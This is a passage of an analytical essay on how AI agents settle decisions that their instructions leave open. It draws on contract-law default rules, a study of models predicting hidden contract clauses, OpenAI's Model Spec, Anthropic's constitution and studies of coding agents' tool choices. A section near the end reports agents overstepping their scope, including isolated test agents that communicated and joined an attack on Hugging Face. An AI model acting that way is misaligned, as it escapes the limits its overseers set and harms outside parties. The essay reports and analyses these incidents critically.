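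Each kind has a counterpart in how agents behave. A copy that writes "30 days" for every shop applies the first. A copy that studies the owner's emails applies the second, though this becomes the first when the emails contain little information, as the calculation above shows. A copy that refuses to open the returns page until the owner names a period applies the third. All copies of a model might share this last habit, but the shops' policies would then differ more because each owner would choose the period.

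Legal defaults also show that rivals can share a default without anyone being disloyal. Both coat shops already trade under the same sales law, which fills in whatever their contracts leave out in the same way. But the law's defaults are public, and a lawyer can tell the owner what they are before she signs anything, whereas she usually cannot look up what a model will do when her instructions leave a decision open.

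Scholars disagree about what default rules should aim at. According to Stone's *Democratic Defaults*, on economic accounts defaults should maximise welfare, for instance by giving the parties the terms that are best for them jointly. On accounts based on consent, a default may serve other ends as long as the parties remain free to set their own terms. By analogy, a developer could let its model lean towards generous returns for the customers' sake, provided that owners could easily choose otherwise. That would be a shared aim, though a weak one that gives way to instructions. It would respect the owners' freedom only if they knew about the lean and so could override it.

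Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, points out that some common gaps in contracts, such as a missing price, only divide the gains between the parties, so no single term is best for both. The essay explores favouring whichever side had more bargaining power. An agent mostly avoids a court's difficulty of choosing between the parties, because it has one principal. Return postage is partly a gap of this kind, since what the customer saves the shop pays, and the agent should take the owner's side within the limits of the law and honest dealing. An agent that split the postage as an even-handed judge might would give away money the owner had not agreed to give.

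### How much a document reveals about a missing term

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested whether a court can find out what the particular parties to a contract wanted. Lawyers who prefer the first kind of default often assume it can't. Arbel and Hoffman hid a negotiated clause in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the document. They could check each prediction against the actual clause, which is usually impossible in studies of legal interpretation.

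The main experiment used three contracts from court records that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Arbel and Hoffman wrote a dispute for each and offered four possible outcomes:

- A musician cancels a show after a fall, and his booking agency wants its commission. The hidden clause granted the commission unless the agency's own gross negligence had caused the cancellation.
- An injured worker hires a law firm for a percentage of whatever he recovers. A day later he accepts $60,000 directly from his employer. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full percentage.
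- A tea company predicts that it will need 110,000 extra bottles, and its supplier makes them. The company then refuses to take them. The hidden clause allowed the supplier to charge for stock made on the strength of a forecast.

The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. Random guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Readers and what they saw | Correct |
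|---|---|
| Members of the public, contract without the clause | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges, contract without the clause | about 59% |
| Models, contract without the clause | 88% |
| Models, title of the contract only | 68% |
| Models, contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

The models did far better than people, and much of their success did not depend on reading the contract. They were still right 68 per cent of the time when they saw only the title. Hiding the contract did not lower their accuracy on the law firm's fee or the bottles, but their accuracy on the musician's agreement fell almost to chance because that agreement differed from the usual one. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, which are the starting point in the formula, and one third from the wording of the particular contract,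 which is the sign.

The models may have made too little use of the contract's text. When a contract was rewritten to favour the other side, the models changed their predictions accordingly, but Arbel and Hoffman describe them as "excessively obstinate". An agent that underestimates how much principals differ would behave the same way. This evidence is limited because it comes from three contracts that the researchers rewrote with a model's help.

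A larger test gave similar results. The same six models predicted one hidden clause in each of 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed with the American securities regulator in 2026, and were right 87 per cent of the time. They were right in 93.6 per cent of cases where the clause matched the usual term in the market or the law, and in 59.8 per cent where it reversed that term. Another model decided which clauses counted as usual, so Arbel and Hoffman treat this difference as suggestive. Accuracy also varied by type of contract. It was 98 per cent for promissory notes, which are highly standardised, 76 per cent for employment agreements and 61 per cent for indemnification provisions.

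The 59.8 per cent figure counts against a strong version of step 2. A model that merely repeated the usual term would get nearly all the reversed clauses wrong, so the text of the particular deal must have changed many of the tested model's answers. Still, the drop from 93.6 per cent shows that relying on defaults gives owners with unusual wishes worse service, even when they leave good clues. This hurts shops that compete by being different the most, while owners with ordinary wishes get good service from almost any copy.

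All six models also got the same five contracts wrong, and in each one the clause reversed a convention. One clause, for example, let a licence holder pass its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. In two of the five cases, all six models chose the same wrong answer. Across the 119 contracts, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54. These models were trained differently, so an owner could switch to another developer's model and still get much the same mistake, and copies of a single model have even more in common.

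A prominent number in a document can also mislead all the models. In 84 runs, they correctly answered that the tea company had to pay for the bottles, but gave the wrong answer every time when asked at what price. In 81 of those runs, the model picked the price in the contract's first section, although the hidden clause set a different one. People did much better on this question. The models evidently used the document, but they gave too much weight to a number that was easy to see and irrelevant. An outdated price list in a shop's files could have the same effect.

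These results probably overstate what an agent could do for the shops. A contract has many related clauses, and a clause the parties did write may leave traces in the others. In the musician's contract, another section said that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. The owners' order has only nine words, so unless the shop's files are detailed, the copy is closer to a model given only the title. An agent also doesn't get four options to choose from. When the models had to write the missing provision themselves for a further 145 agreements, another model graded them right 53 per cent of the time when they had only a description of the dispute, and 61 per cent when they had the contract.

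The method also provides no evidence about terms that the parties never agreed on, because every hidden clause recorded an agreement. It is unclear whether unwritten terms are easier or harder to predict than written ones, and Arbel and Hoffman see reasons for both. People tend to write down what is not obvious, which would make the hidden clauses unusually hard to predict. But models have been trained on many written clauses, which may make them unusually easy.

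### Filling a gap during the work

The comparison with courts breaks down over timing. A court fills a gap after the event, and an agent fills it during the work.

When a court rules, everyone already knows which contingency occurred. The judge settles one question after hearing both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review. The agent settles the return period, the postage and the markdowns in one afternoon, with no one arguing the other side and often no one reading what it decided. The agent may not notice that it made a choice. A mistaken judgment in a contract case mainly harms one of two parties, but a mistaken default can reach every shop that uses the model before anyone complains.

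But unlike a judge, the agent can simply ask what was meant. Once a dispute has begun, each party has a reason to give whatever answer favours it, but the shop owner has no such reason to mislead her own agent while the work is going on. Asking would interrupt her, but it could replace a sign that has 30 days of noise with one that has almost none.

Timing also changes how a penalty default works. In contract law, a buyer who knows that leaving out the quantity can make the contract unenforceable writes it in in advance. If an agent quietly applied an unwelcome return period in the hope that its owner would object, she would learn of it from angry customers. To make her speak up in time, the agent has to tell her about the gap or stop work until she fills it.

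Arbel and Hoffman propose that the parties name a model in their contract whose reading will carry weight in a later dispute, then run the draft through it before they sign to see how it fills each gap. If they still leave a gap, they might both like the model's prediction, or one of them might dislike it and keep quiet to avoid reopening the negotiations. A shop owner could likewise ask the agent, before it starts, what it would do at each gap. Her silence would then be better evidence that she agrees than it is now, because she would have seen the agent's answers and would have no counterparty to hide her objections from.

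An agent's choices can also become evidence for later choices. Courts rarely have this problem, since a contract does not change while a judge reads it. Suppose shop A's copy sets 28.5 days on the basis of the poor sign. Next winter a new copy finds 28.5 days in the shop's settings and takes it for the owner's own policy, a sign with only 5 days of noise. It gives the figure a weight of 0.8 and chooses 0.8 × 28.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 28.8 days. The owner still wants 15. The new copy expects to miss her wish by about 4.5 days but misses by almost 14, because it mistook a figure based mostly on the model's first guess for her policy. The owner's failure to object all winter is some evidence that she accepts 28.5 days, but she may never have looked at the setting.

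## What developers' written rules say about silent instructions

Outsiders can inspect a developer's written rules more easily than anything else that can settle an open decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need good judgment where their instructions are silent. Anthropic published its document, Claude's constitution, in January 2026.

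Both documents set out what a model should treat as evidence of its principal's wishes, how much evidence it needs before it acts, and when it should check with somebody first. Neither covers details such as return periods or the price of coats. Shared rules could make the two shops' copies behave alike, but rules that require each copy to study its own owner closely could also make them behave differently.

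### The order of authority

The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) set out five levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Level | What it contains | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Spec, mostly prohibitions | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's other rules | OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from a business that builds on the model, and some defaults | Higher levels; the business can also switch off the defaults |
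| User | Instructions from the person using the product, and some defaults | Higher levels; the user can also switch off the defaults |
| Guideline | The weakest defaults | Any instruction, or even a hint |

A "developer" in this ranking is OpenAI's customer, not OpenAI. If a software company uses the model to build an AI shop manager and rents it to both coat shops, the company is the developer and the shop owners are users, so the company's instructions outrank the owners'. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compares the 2026 edition with an earlier one and finds the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

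Anything the model reads or writes during the work, including web pages, tool output and its own earlier messages, has no authority by default. A returns page in the shop's files is therefore not an instruction, though a copy of the model can treat it as evidence of what the owner wants. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an October 2025 clarification lets models give relevant tool output implicit authority in some cases, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

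The ranking could also help with figures that an earlier copy chose, such as the 28.5 days that a later copy mistook for the owner's policy. Since a model's own messages carry no authority, the later copy should not defer to that figure. But it can set the figure aside only if the shop's records show who chose it.

### Defaults that give way

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Each default has a level, which determines how much evidence the model needs to depart from it. A hint is enough to override a guideline, such as one about tone, but a user-level default, such as objectivity, changes only when someone explicitly asks.

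Suppose the Spec had a default return period of 30 days, which it does not. At the guideline level, a copy could use hints to make the weighted guess described earlier, but at the user level it would have to stay at 30 days until the owner named another figure. The user-level rule would raise the typical error only slightly when the hints are poor, from about 9.5 days to 10, but would more than double it when they are good, from 4.5 days to 10.

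OpenAI accepts this drawback for truthfulness and objectivity because it wants any change in them to be visible. In an example from the 2026 edition that thezvi reproduces, a user who said in an earlier conversation that they are a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still report what both supporters and critics of the decision say. Users can ask for a partisan view, but the model should not infer that request from what they would probably like to hear.

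OpenAI also has a reason for written defaults that involves making copies of a model behave more alike. A model could in theory derive much of its behaviour from a few broad principles, but OpenAI argues that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts" and makes the model easier to understand. This helps the shop owners, who can read a published default and override it. But the published defaults mostly cover how a model communicates and handles risk, not how to run a shop.

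The latest edition leaves style more to each user's preferences. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance on the grounds that answers should adapt to each user's language, culture and circumstances. The user's comments and context now serve as evidence of what they prefer. But a model that knows nothing about the user still falls back on a default style learned in training, and without a published guideline, it is harder to find out what that style is.

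### Reading unstated wishes

The 2025 edition tells the model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent remains unclear, the model should either give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess. It should also state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. An agent that doesn't know its user's goals should be even more careful and limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

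OpenAI also wrote that, in making these guesses, the model should generally start by assuming that a user has goals like those of an "average, reasonable human being", and that it should not ask trivial questions. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it should also assume that the user has a weak preference for kindness, truth, self-actualisation and human flourishing.

This has the form of a shared guess, because it is an assumption about the user and gives way to evidence. But OpenAI chose it as an assumption it would like models to make, and did not claim to have measured how much users care about kindness. The developer's own value is therefore treated as an estimate of what the principal wants. At the coat shops, it might make both copies slightly more likely to refund worn coats. An owner could remove this effect by saying that she wants to be strict.

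The 2026 edition gives more attention to how a model should use what it knows about a particular person. For example, a model helping a user compare job offers can apply a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. It must make that assumption visible and let the user correct it, Infobae reports.

In another example, a user asks for chicken pad Thai from any nearby restaurant for under $20. The model finds an old order in the user's email that mentions a severe peanut allergy. It should ask the user whether to add a note to the order, rather than ignore the allergy or tell the restaurant without asking. thezvi finds the example odd, since pad Thai normally contains peanuts and someone with a severe allergy would be unlikely to order it. Still, the example separates having good evidence of what someone needs from having permission to tell a third party about it, which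 an agent could easily confuse.

The new edition also limits how a model can use its guesses about what someone would want after further thought. The model can point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Under this rule, a copy whose owner has never thought about prices in a cold snap should ask her rather than act as though she had decided.

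This rule partly conflicts with the aim of letting agents work alone. A long task may raise dozens of questions the owner has never considered, and she delegated it so that she wouldn't have to consider them all. The rule is easiest to apply to a few large decisions that the agent can recognise in advance.

### Scope and side effects

In September 2025 OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world. Under these principles, an agent and its user should agree on a *scope of autonomy*, which sets out the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause (including time and money spent), and when it must stop for approval. A product's design can set the scope, for example through a coding tool's option to apply changes automatically. Otherwise the agent can propose a scope before it starts.

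OpenAI illustrates this with a business trip to London. The user gives the dates and the district, and asks the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. The agent replies with a plan in which it proposes a total budget of $4,000, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user had mentioned neither a budget nor non-stop flights, so the plan lets them see two open decisions while these are still easy to change.

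The 2025 edition requires the agent to stay within the agreed scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. Any agents it delegates work to must observe the same scope. The agent must not hack, deceive or acquire resources unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. The 2026 edition adds that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or by acting indirectly.

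A scope limits the damage an open decision can do, but it doesn't settle the decision. If an owner allows any return period between 14 and 60 days, the copy must still choose one. The scope must also be broad enough to be useful. If it is too narrow, the agent has to keep asking for confirmation, and OpenAI warns that too many requests may teach the user to approve everything automatically.

Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer actions it can undo. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, it should suggest archiving them instead. All copies share this caution, and it usually protects the principal, because she can reverse the choice later.

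But the preference for reversible actions can favour one side of a business decision. A shop can later extend the time it promised a customer for returning a coat, but it can't fairly shorten it. A copy following this preference might therefore start with a short period at both shops. This would suit the cheap shop, whose owner wants 15 days, but the expensive shop might lose a regular customer, which is also hard to undo. Applying the rule well requires knowing what each owner would find hard to repair.

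The 2026 edition moved the principle on side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports that, according to the AI model Opus, it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. Only explicit instructions override user-level principles, so an owner who says nothing about side effects should still get a cautious agent. A related rule, still at the root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise.

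### Claude's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment and less on ranked rules. In its constitution, the company asks Claude to find the most plausible reading of what a principal wants, and distinguishes between immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata (the unstated standards a good result should meet). Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. The same person probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language, but might never think to say so.

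At the coat shops, the owners' immediate desire is to have someone run returns and pricing this winter. The expensive shop's owner also has a deeper goal, to keep her regular customers, and that goal affects the return period and the refund for a worn coat. Her unstated standards might rule out an "everything must go" banner, even if it would sell coats.

Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several suggestions. If a user wants an essay to flow better, they probably don't want Claude to change the essay's argument. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and should respect decisions that belong to the principal. Operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that deploy Claude, can make reasonable product decisions without justifying them.

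The constitution says that on long autonomous tasks, waiting for a person can take a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and carrying on with other work, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. When it meets an obstacle, such as a denied permission, it should be wary of any reasoning that the restriction doesn't apply and the task can go ahead. Reporting that it can't do the task as specified is better than getting around a safeguard.

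Anthropic also suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, then adjusting for the ways Claude differs from a human. One difference it lists is that every copy of a model generation has the same weights, so the copies' choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

A developer has therefore stated much of step 3 in its own rules. The passage has no measurements, however, and does not distinguish copies that receive the same input from copies with different principals. The developer's concern about repeated mistakes matches the argument's weaker conclusion, that rivals come to depend on the same estimates. The passage contains no claim that copies serving rivals would work towards a common end.

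Anthropic also asks Claude, which usually cannot verify who sent a message, to imagine everyone who might plausibly send it and choose the way of responding that would be best overall. This advice is mainly for requests that could cause harm, where one dangerous sender can outweigh many harmless ones. If a copy of Claude used the same method to set a shop's return period, it would pick the best single policy for all shop owners and ignore what made its own owner unusual. The advice on final goals and unstated standards instead leads Claude to focus on the particular principal.

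### Which decisions go to the principal

Under both documents, a model should settle many of the same decisions by inferring what its principal wants. The documents differ more over what should guide the model when its choices affect other people.

| Open decision | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Infer from the user's comments and context | Infer from unstated standards |
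| An unstated detail of the task | Infer the intent; state assumptions and ask where appropriate | Find the most plausible reading; ask if it is genuinely ambiguous |
| Whether to take sides in politics | Stay objective unless explicitly asked | Stay balanced by default; operators can change this |
| A step that is hard to undo | Avoid or check, unless the user explicitly relaxes the rule | Take special care, and consider a pause for confirmation |
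| Harm to a third party that no instruction mentions | Apply the Spec's rules on harm and side effects | Weigh the costs and benefits with Claude's own ethical judgment |

Both developers therefore reserve some open decisions for themselves. Most owners would probably accept their defaults on objectivity and irreversible steps, but these defaults are not simply estimates of what an owner wants. They are still fairly easy to reconcile with loyalty. An agent that checks before it deletes a customer database is protecting its owner, even if it would do the same for the owner's competitor.

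Harm to third parties is more difficult. Suppose the law lets both shops raise coat prices in a cold snap. Under the 2025 Spec, the copy would have to work out what its owner wants and could not act as an enforcer of morality, but it could consider third parties' plausible preferences when interpreting an instruction. Under the constitution, the copy should respect the owner's decision about her own prices but also care about the people who need coats. A copy that followed either document would probably tell the owner that she could raise prices, mention that customers might resent it, and do what she decided.

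The difference might show in decisions too small to mention to the owner. If a copy handles hundreds of late returns over the winter and cares a little about each customer, its leniency could add up to a substantial sum. A copy that only tried to estimate the owner's wishes could be just as lenient if it had learned to assume that people are generally kind, and the owner would see the same totals.

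### Where long-term ends should come from

The difference over third parties stems from a dispute about whether a model should have long-term ends of its own. OpenAI holds that the ends should come from instructions. Under the heading "No other objectives", which OpenAI added in September 2025, the model may pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and the instructions it receives. It must not pursue any of these shared aims as an end in itself: revenue for OpenAI, its own survival, accumulating resources or enforcing morality.

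The rule applies to good ends as well. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is its own goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to obey only the instructions that it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a vast number of people.

In its constitution, Anthropic holds that a model should have good values of its own, rather than care only about conforming to an outside source such as a person, an institution or a document. Anthropic grants that an AI trained only to conform might be less likely to undermine human oversight on the basis of its own values. But if that AI ever stopped caring about conformity, it would have no other ethical grounding. Anthropic also worries that training for obedience and indifference could generalise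 badly, and could produce minds unlike any that people have experience with.

Anthropic does not want Claude simply to act on its own view of what is right, either. Anthropic gives priority to what it calls broad safety, which includes not undermining people's ability to correct or shut down AI systems, and not taking high-stakes actions that Claude's principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Claude can still object, propose an alternative or decline to take part. Anthropic calls this approach a middle ground and admits that it has some of the risks of both extremes.

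Mowshowitz favours trained-in values here. In the new Spec, OpenAI cut back passages about kindness, loving humanity and curiosity, and described this as removing style guidance. Mowshowitz replies that loving humanity is not a matter of style, and he would have ranked it higher. He thinks the Spec is still a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and that this difference has, if anything, grown. By contrast, CNA's news report *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes OpenAI's reorganisation of the Spec around five values as an echo of Anthropic's approach.

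Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI lists five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and is exploring ways to train models to internalise them. It said in March that reliability would increasingly depend on dispositions such as respecting scopes and tracking intent over time. Most of the five values concern how a model should serve people, and they still leave the choice of long-term goals to its principals.

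An advantage of instructed ends is that the two shops' copies should work toward different ends. One works for the cheap shop's success and the other for its competitor's, though both use the same method of finding out what an owner wants. But the instructions don't settle an open decision. Each copy must still infer its end from a nine-word order, and anything training contributed to that inference will affect both shops.

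With trained-in values, the copies openly share an aim that does not depend on their owners, though Anthropic restricts what Claude may do to pursue it. Because of these values, neither copy would help its owner defraud customers, even if nobody had written a rule against that particular fraud. But a mistake in the values would appear at both shops, and explaining more about the business might not correct it. Anthropic's approach thus accepts a limited version of what the argument predicts. OpenAI's approach forbids shared aims, but that rule works only as well as the training meant to enforce it.

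### How far models keep to the rules

OpenAI does not claim that its models fully follow the Spec, and said so again with the October 2026 edition. Its earlier explanation gives several reasons why they might not. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec, accidentally teach behaviour that the Spec rules out, and fail to cover every situation that arises in use. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

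The last two reasons matter most for decisions that instructions leave open. Training is less likely to have covered a choice that the principal did not foresee, so written rules may be least reliable in the cases where an agent depends on them most.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI reports that compliance has improved broadly over time, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. The tests try to cover as many of the Spec's assertions as possible with a small number of examples. They can show that a model has misunderstood a rule, but they are less suited to showing whether it still follows the rule hundreds of decisions into a task.

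Agents have broken limits of this kind in ordinary work. For example, coding agents given vague instructions went beyond the intended scope in most runs on some shared systems. More serious cases occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI described how long-horizon models, which work on one task for a long time, had gone beyond the limits set for them. METR reported in August that, during a test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated and joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

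These cases are a reason not to rely on the documents to describe what agents do. The Hugging Face attack had real effects outside the test, which the rule about treating side effects as real should prevent. The cases are much weaker evidence that copies abandon their principals for a common end. CNA describes the attack as a case of models breaking rules while pursuing their assigned goals. None of these agents were serving rival principals. The agents that joined forces against Hugging Face were all working on OpenAI's test, so no agent had to betray its principal to help another.

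## How alike the choices of one model's copies are

Software development is a good place to test the argument's third step, that all copies of a model have the same defaults. A coding agent that gets a vague request often has to choose a product, and its choice stays visible in the code. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Claude Code 2,430 requests that named no product, such as "add user authentication".

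The requests covered 20 categories of tool, such as databases, payments and email, with five wordings for each category. Ong and Vikati tested three Claude models on four newly started projects, including a task manager and an invoicing app. They made each request three times per model and reset the project every time, so that no run had access to an earlier run's work.

Amplifying (2026), which published the study, sells products that help makers of developer tools measure and improve how coding agents find and use their tools. It therefore benefits if those companies believe that agents' defaults matter a great deal and that vendors can change them. But it published the prompts and raw answers, so others can check the results. Another weakness is that Claude agents recorded the main tool in each answer, and a manual check of 50 of these records found about 85 per cent accurate. Random mistakes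 would make copies look less alike than they are, while a misreading that the Claude agents repeated would make them look more alike.

### Repeating the same request

When the model, the request and the project stayed the same, all three runs chose the same tool for 73 per cent of requests. Only two agreed for 25 per cent, and all three differed for 2.5 per cent. When only two runs agree, one of the three pairs matches, so two copies chose the same tool in about 81 per cent of cases (0.73 + 0.25/3).

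This is the most direct comparison of copies, because the runs differed only by chance. Runs in Brief's one-ticket experiment agreed even more closely, but on only one request. Repeated runs of some *LHAW* tasks had different outcomes.

Copies that agree 81 per cent of the time can still produce quite different results. Suppose two copies with identical input had an 81 per cent chance of agreeing on each of the coat shops' six open decisions, independently of the others. They would agree on about five of the six on average, but on all six less than three times in ten.

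Agreement also varied a lot between categories, and a category where the runs agreed was not always one where the wording made no difference:

| Category | All three runs chose the same tool | Wordings that led to the same top tool |
|---|---|---|
| Package managers, which install other software | 93% | 3 of 5 |
| Payments | 87% | 5 of 5 |
| Databases | 80% | 5 of 5 |
| Email | 67% | 4 of 5 |
| Login systems | 60% | 5 of 5 |
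| Feature flags, which switch features on and off | 53% | 4 of 5 |
| Live updates | 40% | 2 of 5 or fewer |

The runs agreed most in categories with a clear market leader, so the agreement may not come from the model. For example, the runs picked GitHub Actions, which can test code automatically whenever it changes, 94 per cent of the time in its category, but a human developer who already keeps code on GitHub might well choose it too. The study did not compare the runs with human developers, and Ong and Vikati say they cannot tell whether a tool is picked because it is good or because it appears often in the training data.

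The counts of picks also leave out about 15 per cent of the answers, because the Claude agents could not identify a main tool in them. In 136 of these answers, Claude Code had asked a question before choosing. The results therefore mostly describe copies that went ahead without asking.

### Changing the wording or the project

On average, 76 per cent of the wordings in a category led to the same top tool. For package managers, copies given the same wording nearly always agreed, but two of the five wordings led to a different tool. Two owners who want the same thing can therefore get different results because they word the request differently.

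Some of these changes make sense, since the wording can contain a hint. Someone who asks for a fast tool has told the agent more than someone who just asks what to use. But when rewording adds no information, a choice that changes with it probably doesn't reflect a shared aim, because such an aim shouldn't depend on how the owner phrases a request. Amplifying also reports that the same questions about developer tools led to different choices in English and in Chinese.

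The project affected the choices more than the wording of the request did. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the requests with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, and collected 810 answers. In 13 of the 20 categories, the most common choice changed when the project changed.

Some of these changes were unavoidable. Fable tested the Python project with pytest and the JavaScript projects with Vitest, because each tool works with only one language. In other cases Fable had a real choice, such as how to send email. The task manager was designed for a type of hosting that makes it hard to send mail directly, and Fable usually picked an email service called Resend for it. The data-processing project's server could send its own mail, and Fable wrote the mail code itself in 60 per cent of the answers for that project.

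This refutes a crude version of step 3, in which copies do the same thing everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against the version that matters for loyalty. The projects differed in their technology, and nothing in them indicated that one owner was thrifty while another would pay for the best service. The results therefore show that defaults vary with technical facts, but not whether they also vary with differences between principals.

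They also fit the earlier point that shops with the same software may get the same choices from their copies. If one shop has an old system that a relative wrote and the other rents a modern one, their copies may make different technical choices even if the owners want the same thing.

### Changing the model

Ong and Vikati compared three different models rather than copies of one model. They report that all three had the same favourite tool in 18 of the 20 categories when compared within the same programming language. Agreement was lower in the study's tables for each project, where the three models shared a favourite in only 38 of 54 combinations of project and category, or 70 per cent.

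Some differences were large. For the task manager, Sonnet 4.5 picked Prisma, a tool for working with databases, in 79 per cent of its answers, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a newer tool, every time. A shop that updates its agent can therefore get different defaults even if its owner changes nothing else.

Newer models are also more likely to write the code themselves instead of using a product. Custom code made up 11 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's picks and 21.4 per cent of Fable 5's. The change was greatest for caches, which store results temporarily so that a program doesn't have to compute them again. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57 per cent of its cache picks.

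Claude Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month as Fable 5's, wrote custom code in 20.5 per cent of its picks. Amplifying compared the two models' most common answers to 248 requests and found that they agreed on whether to build or buy in 95 per cent of cases, and on the exact tool in 80 per cent. When a request asked which feature-flag service to use, Fable 5 chose PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 split its nine picks among three services.

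If each of the two models wrote custom code for about a fifth of the requests, chosen at random, they would still agree about 67 per cent of the time, mostly because both would usually choose an existing tool. The actual figure of 95 per cent is well above that, but part of the difference must come from the tasks, since both models have good reason to use an existing payment service and to write a simple cache themselves. So the figure doesn't show that the models share 95 per cent of some attitude.

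Amplifying concludes that models of the same generation share the tendency to build. The evidence is only two models, but if the conclusion is right, two shops can have the same default even if they use different Claude models. A new generation could also change that default at many shops in the same month, whether or not their owners want the change.

One of Fable's reasons for writing its own code appeared in an answer about a login system. It explained that Supabase, a service it could have used, needs an account and keys that only a person can create, so it wrote a system that worked without them. An owner might have preferred to spend five minutes opening an account. The more an agent works alone, the more its choices may favour whatever it can finish alone, and every copy shares this reason.

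But in 53 of its 163 custom builds, Fable named a product that could replace its code later. All 16 caches it wrote came with a note naming Redis, a widely used caching product. Owners who read the notes can reverse Fable's decision by switching to the product, though many may never open them.

### Agents from different companies

It would matter little that two shops use copies of the same model if models from different companies made the same choices. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.3. Both agents received the same 60 requests, in 12 categories and across five projects, three times for each project where the request applied. This produced 1,470 answers. Pattern-matching software first recorded the picks, and a manual review of all the answers then corrected the record for 224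 of them.

The agents had the same favourite in seven of the 12 categories. In six of the seven, the favourite was custom code, which is loose agreement because two agents can write different programs. Sometimes the programs were alike too. When asked to control who could do what in the task manager, both agents created the same four roles: owner, admin, member and viewer. Many existing programs use similar roles, so the agents probably learned the same convention.

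Amplifying published the full spread of each agent's picks for the five categories where the favourites differed, so copies of one model can be compared with different models. The probability that two answers from one agent name the same tool is the sum of the squares of the tools' shares of that agent's picks. For one answer from each of two agents, it is the sum, across tools, of the product of the two agents' shares.

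| Category | Two Claude answers match | Two Codex answers match | One of each match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for running JavaScript | 44% | 32% | 16% |
| Search within an app | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Text messages and phone alerts | 40% | 21% | 22% |
| Scheduled tasks | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Running code close to users | 16% | 31% | 11% |
| Average | 29% | 24% | 16% |

On average, two answers from the same agent match more often than a Codex answer and a Claude answer do, as step 3 implies. The table somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it includes only categories where the two agents' favourites differed, and because small samples make the same-agent figures slightly too high. But for search and text messages, two Codex answers match about as often as a Codex answer and a Claude answer do.

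These percentages are low because they combine several projects and wordings. Copies can be far more alike within a single project. For scheduled tasks in the task manager, Claude picked the same tool in 93 per cent of its answers, so two answers chosen at random would match at least 86 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent across all the projects.

Switching to another company's model would therefore change some of a shop's defaults but not others. The contract experiments described earlier also suggest this, since differently trained models made many, but not all, of the same mistakes.

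### Open-ended writing

A shop's agent also writes product descriptions and messages to customers, where many answers are equally acceptable. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied how much models repeat themselves and one another on such requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, selected 100, and had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times.

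The researchers compared the answers using software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two such lists is close to 1 if the texts are alike. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Different models also produced some identical phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

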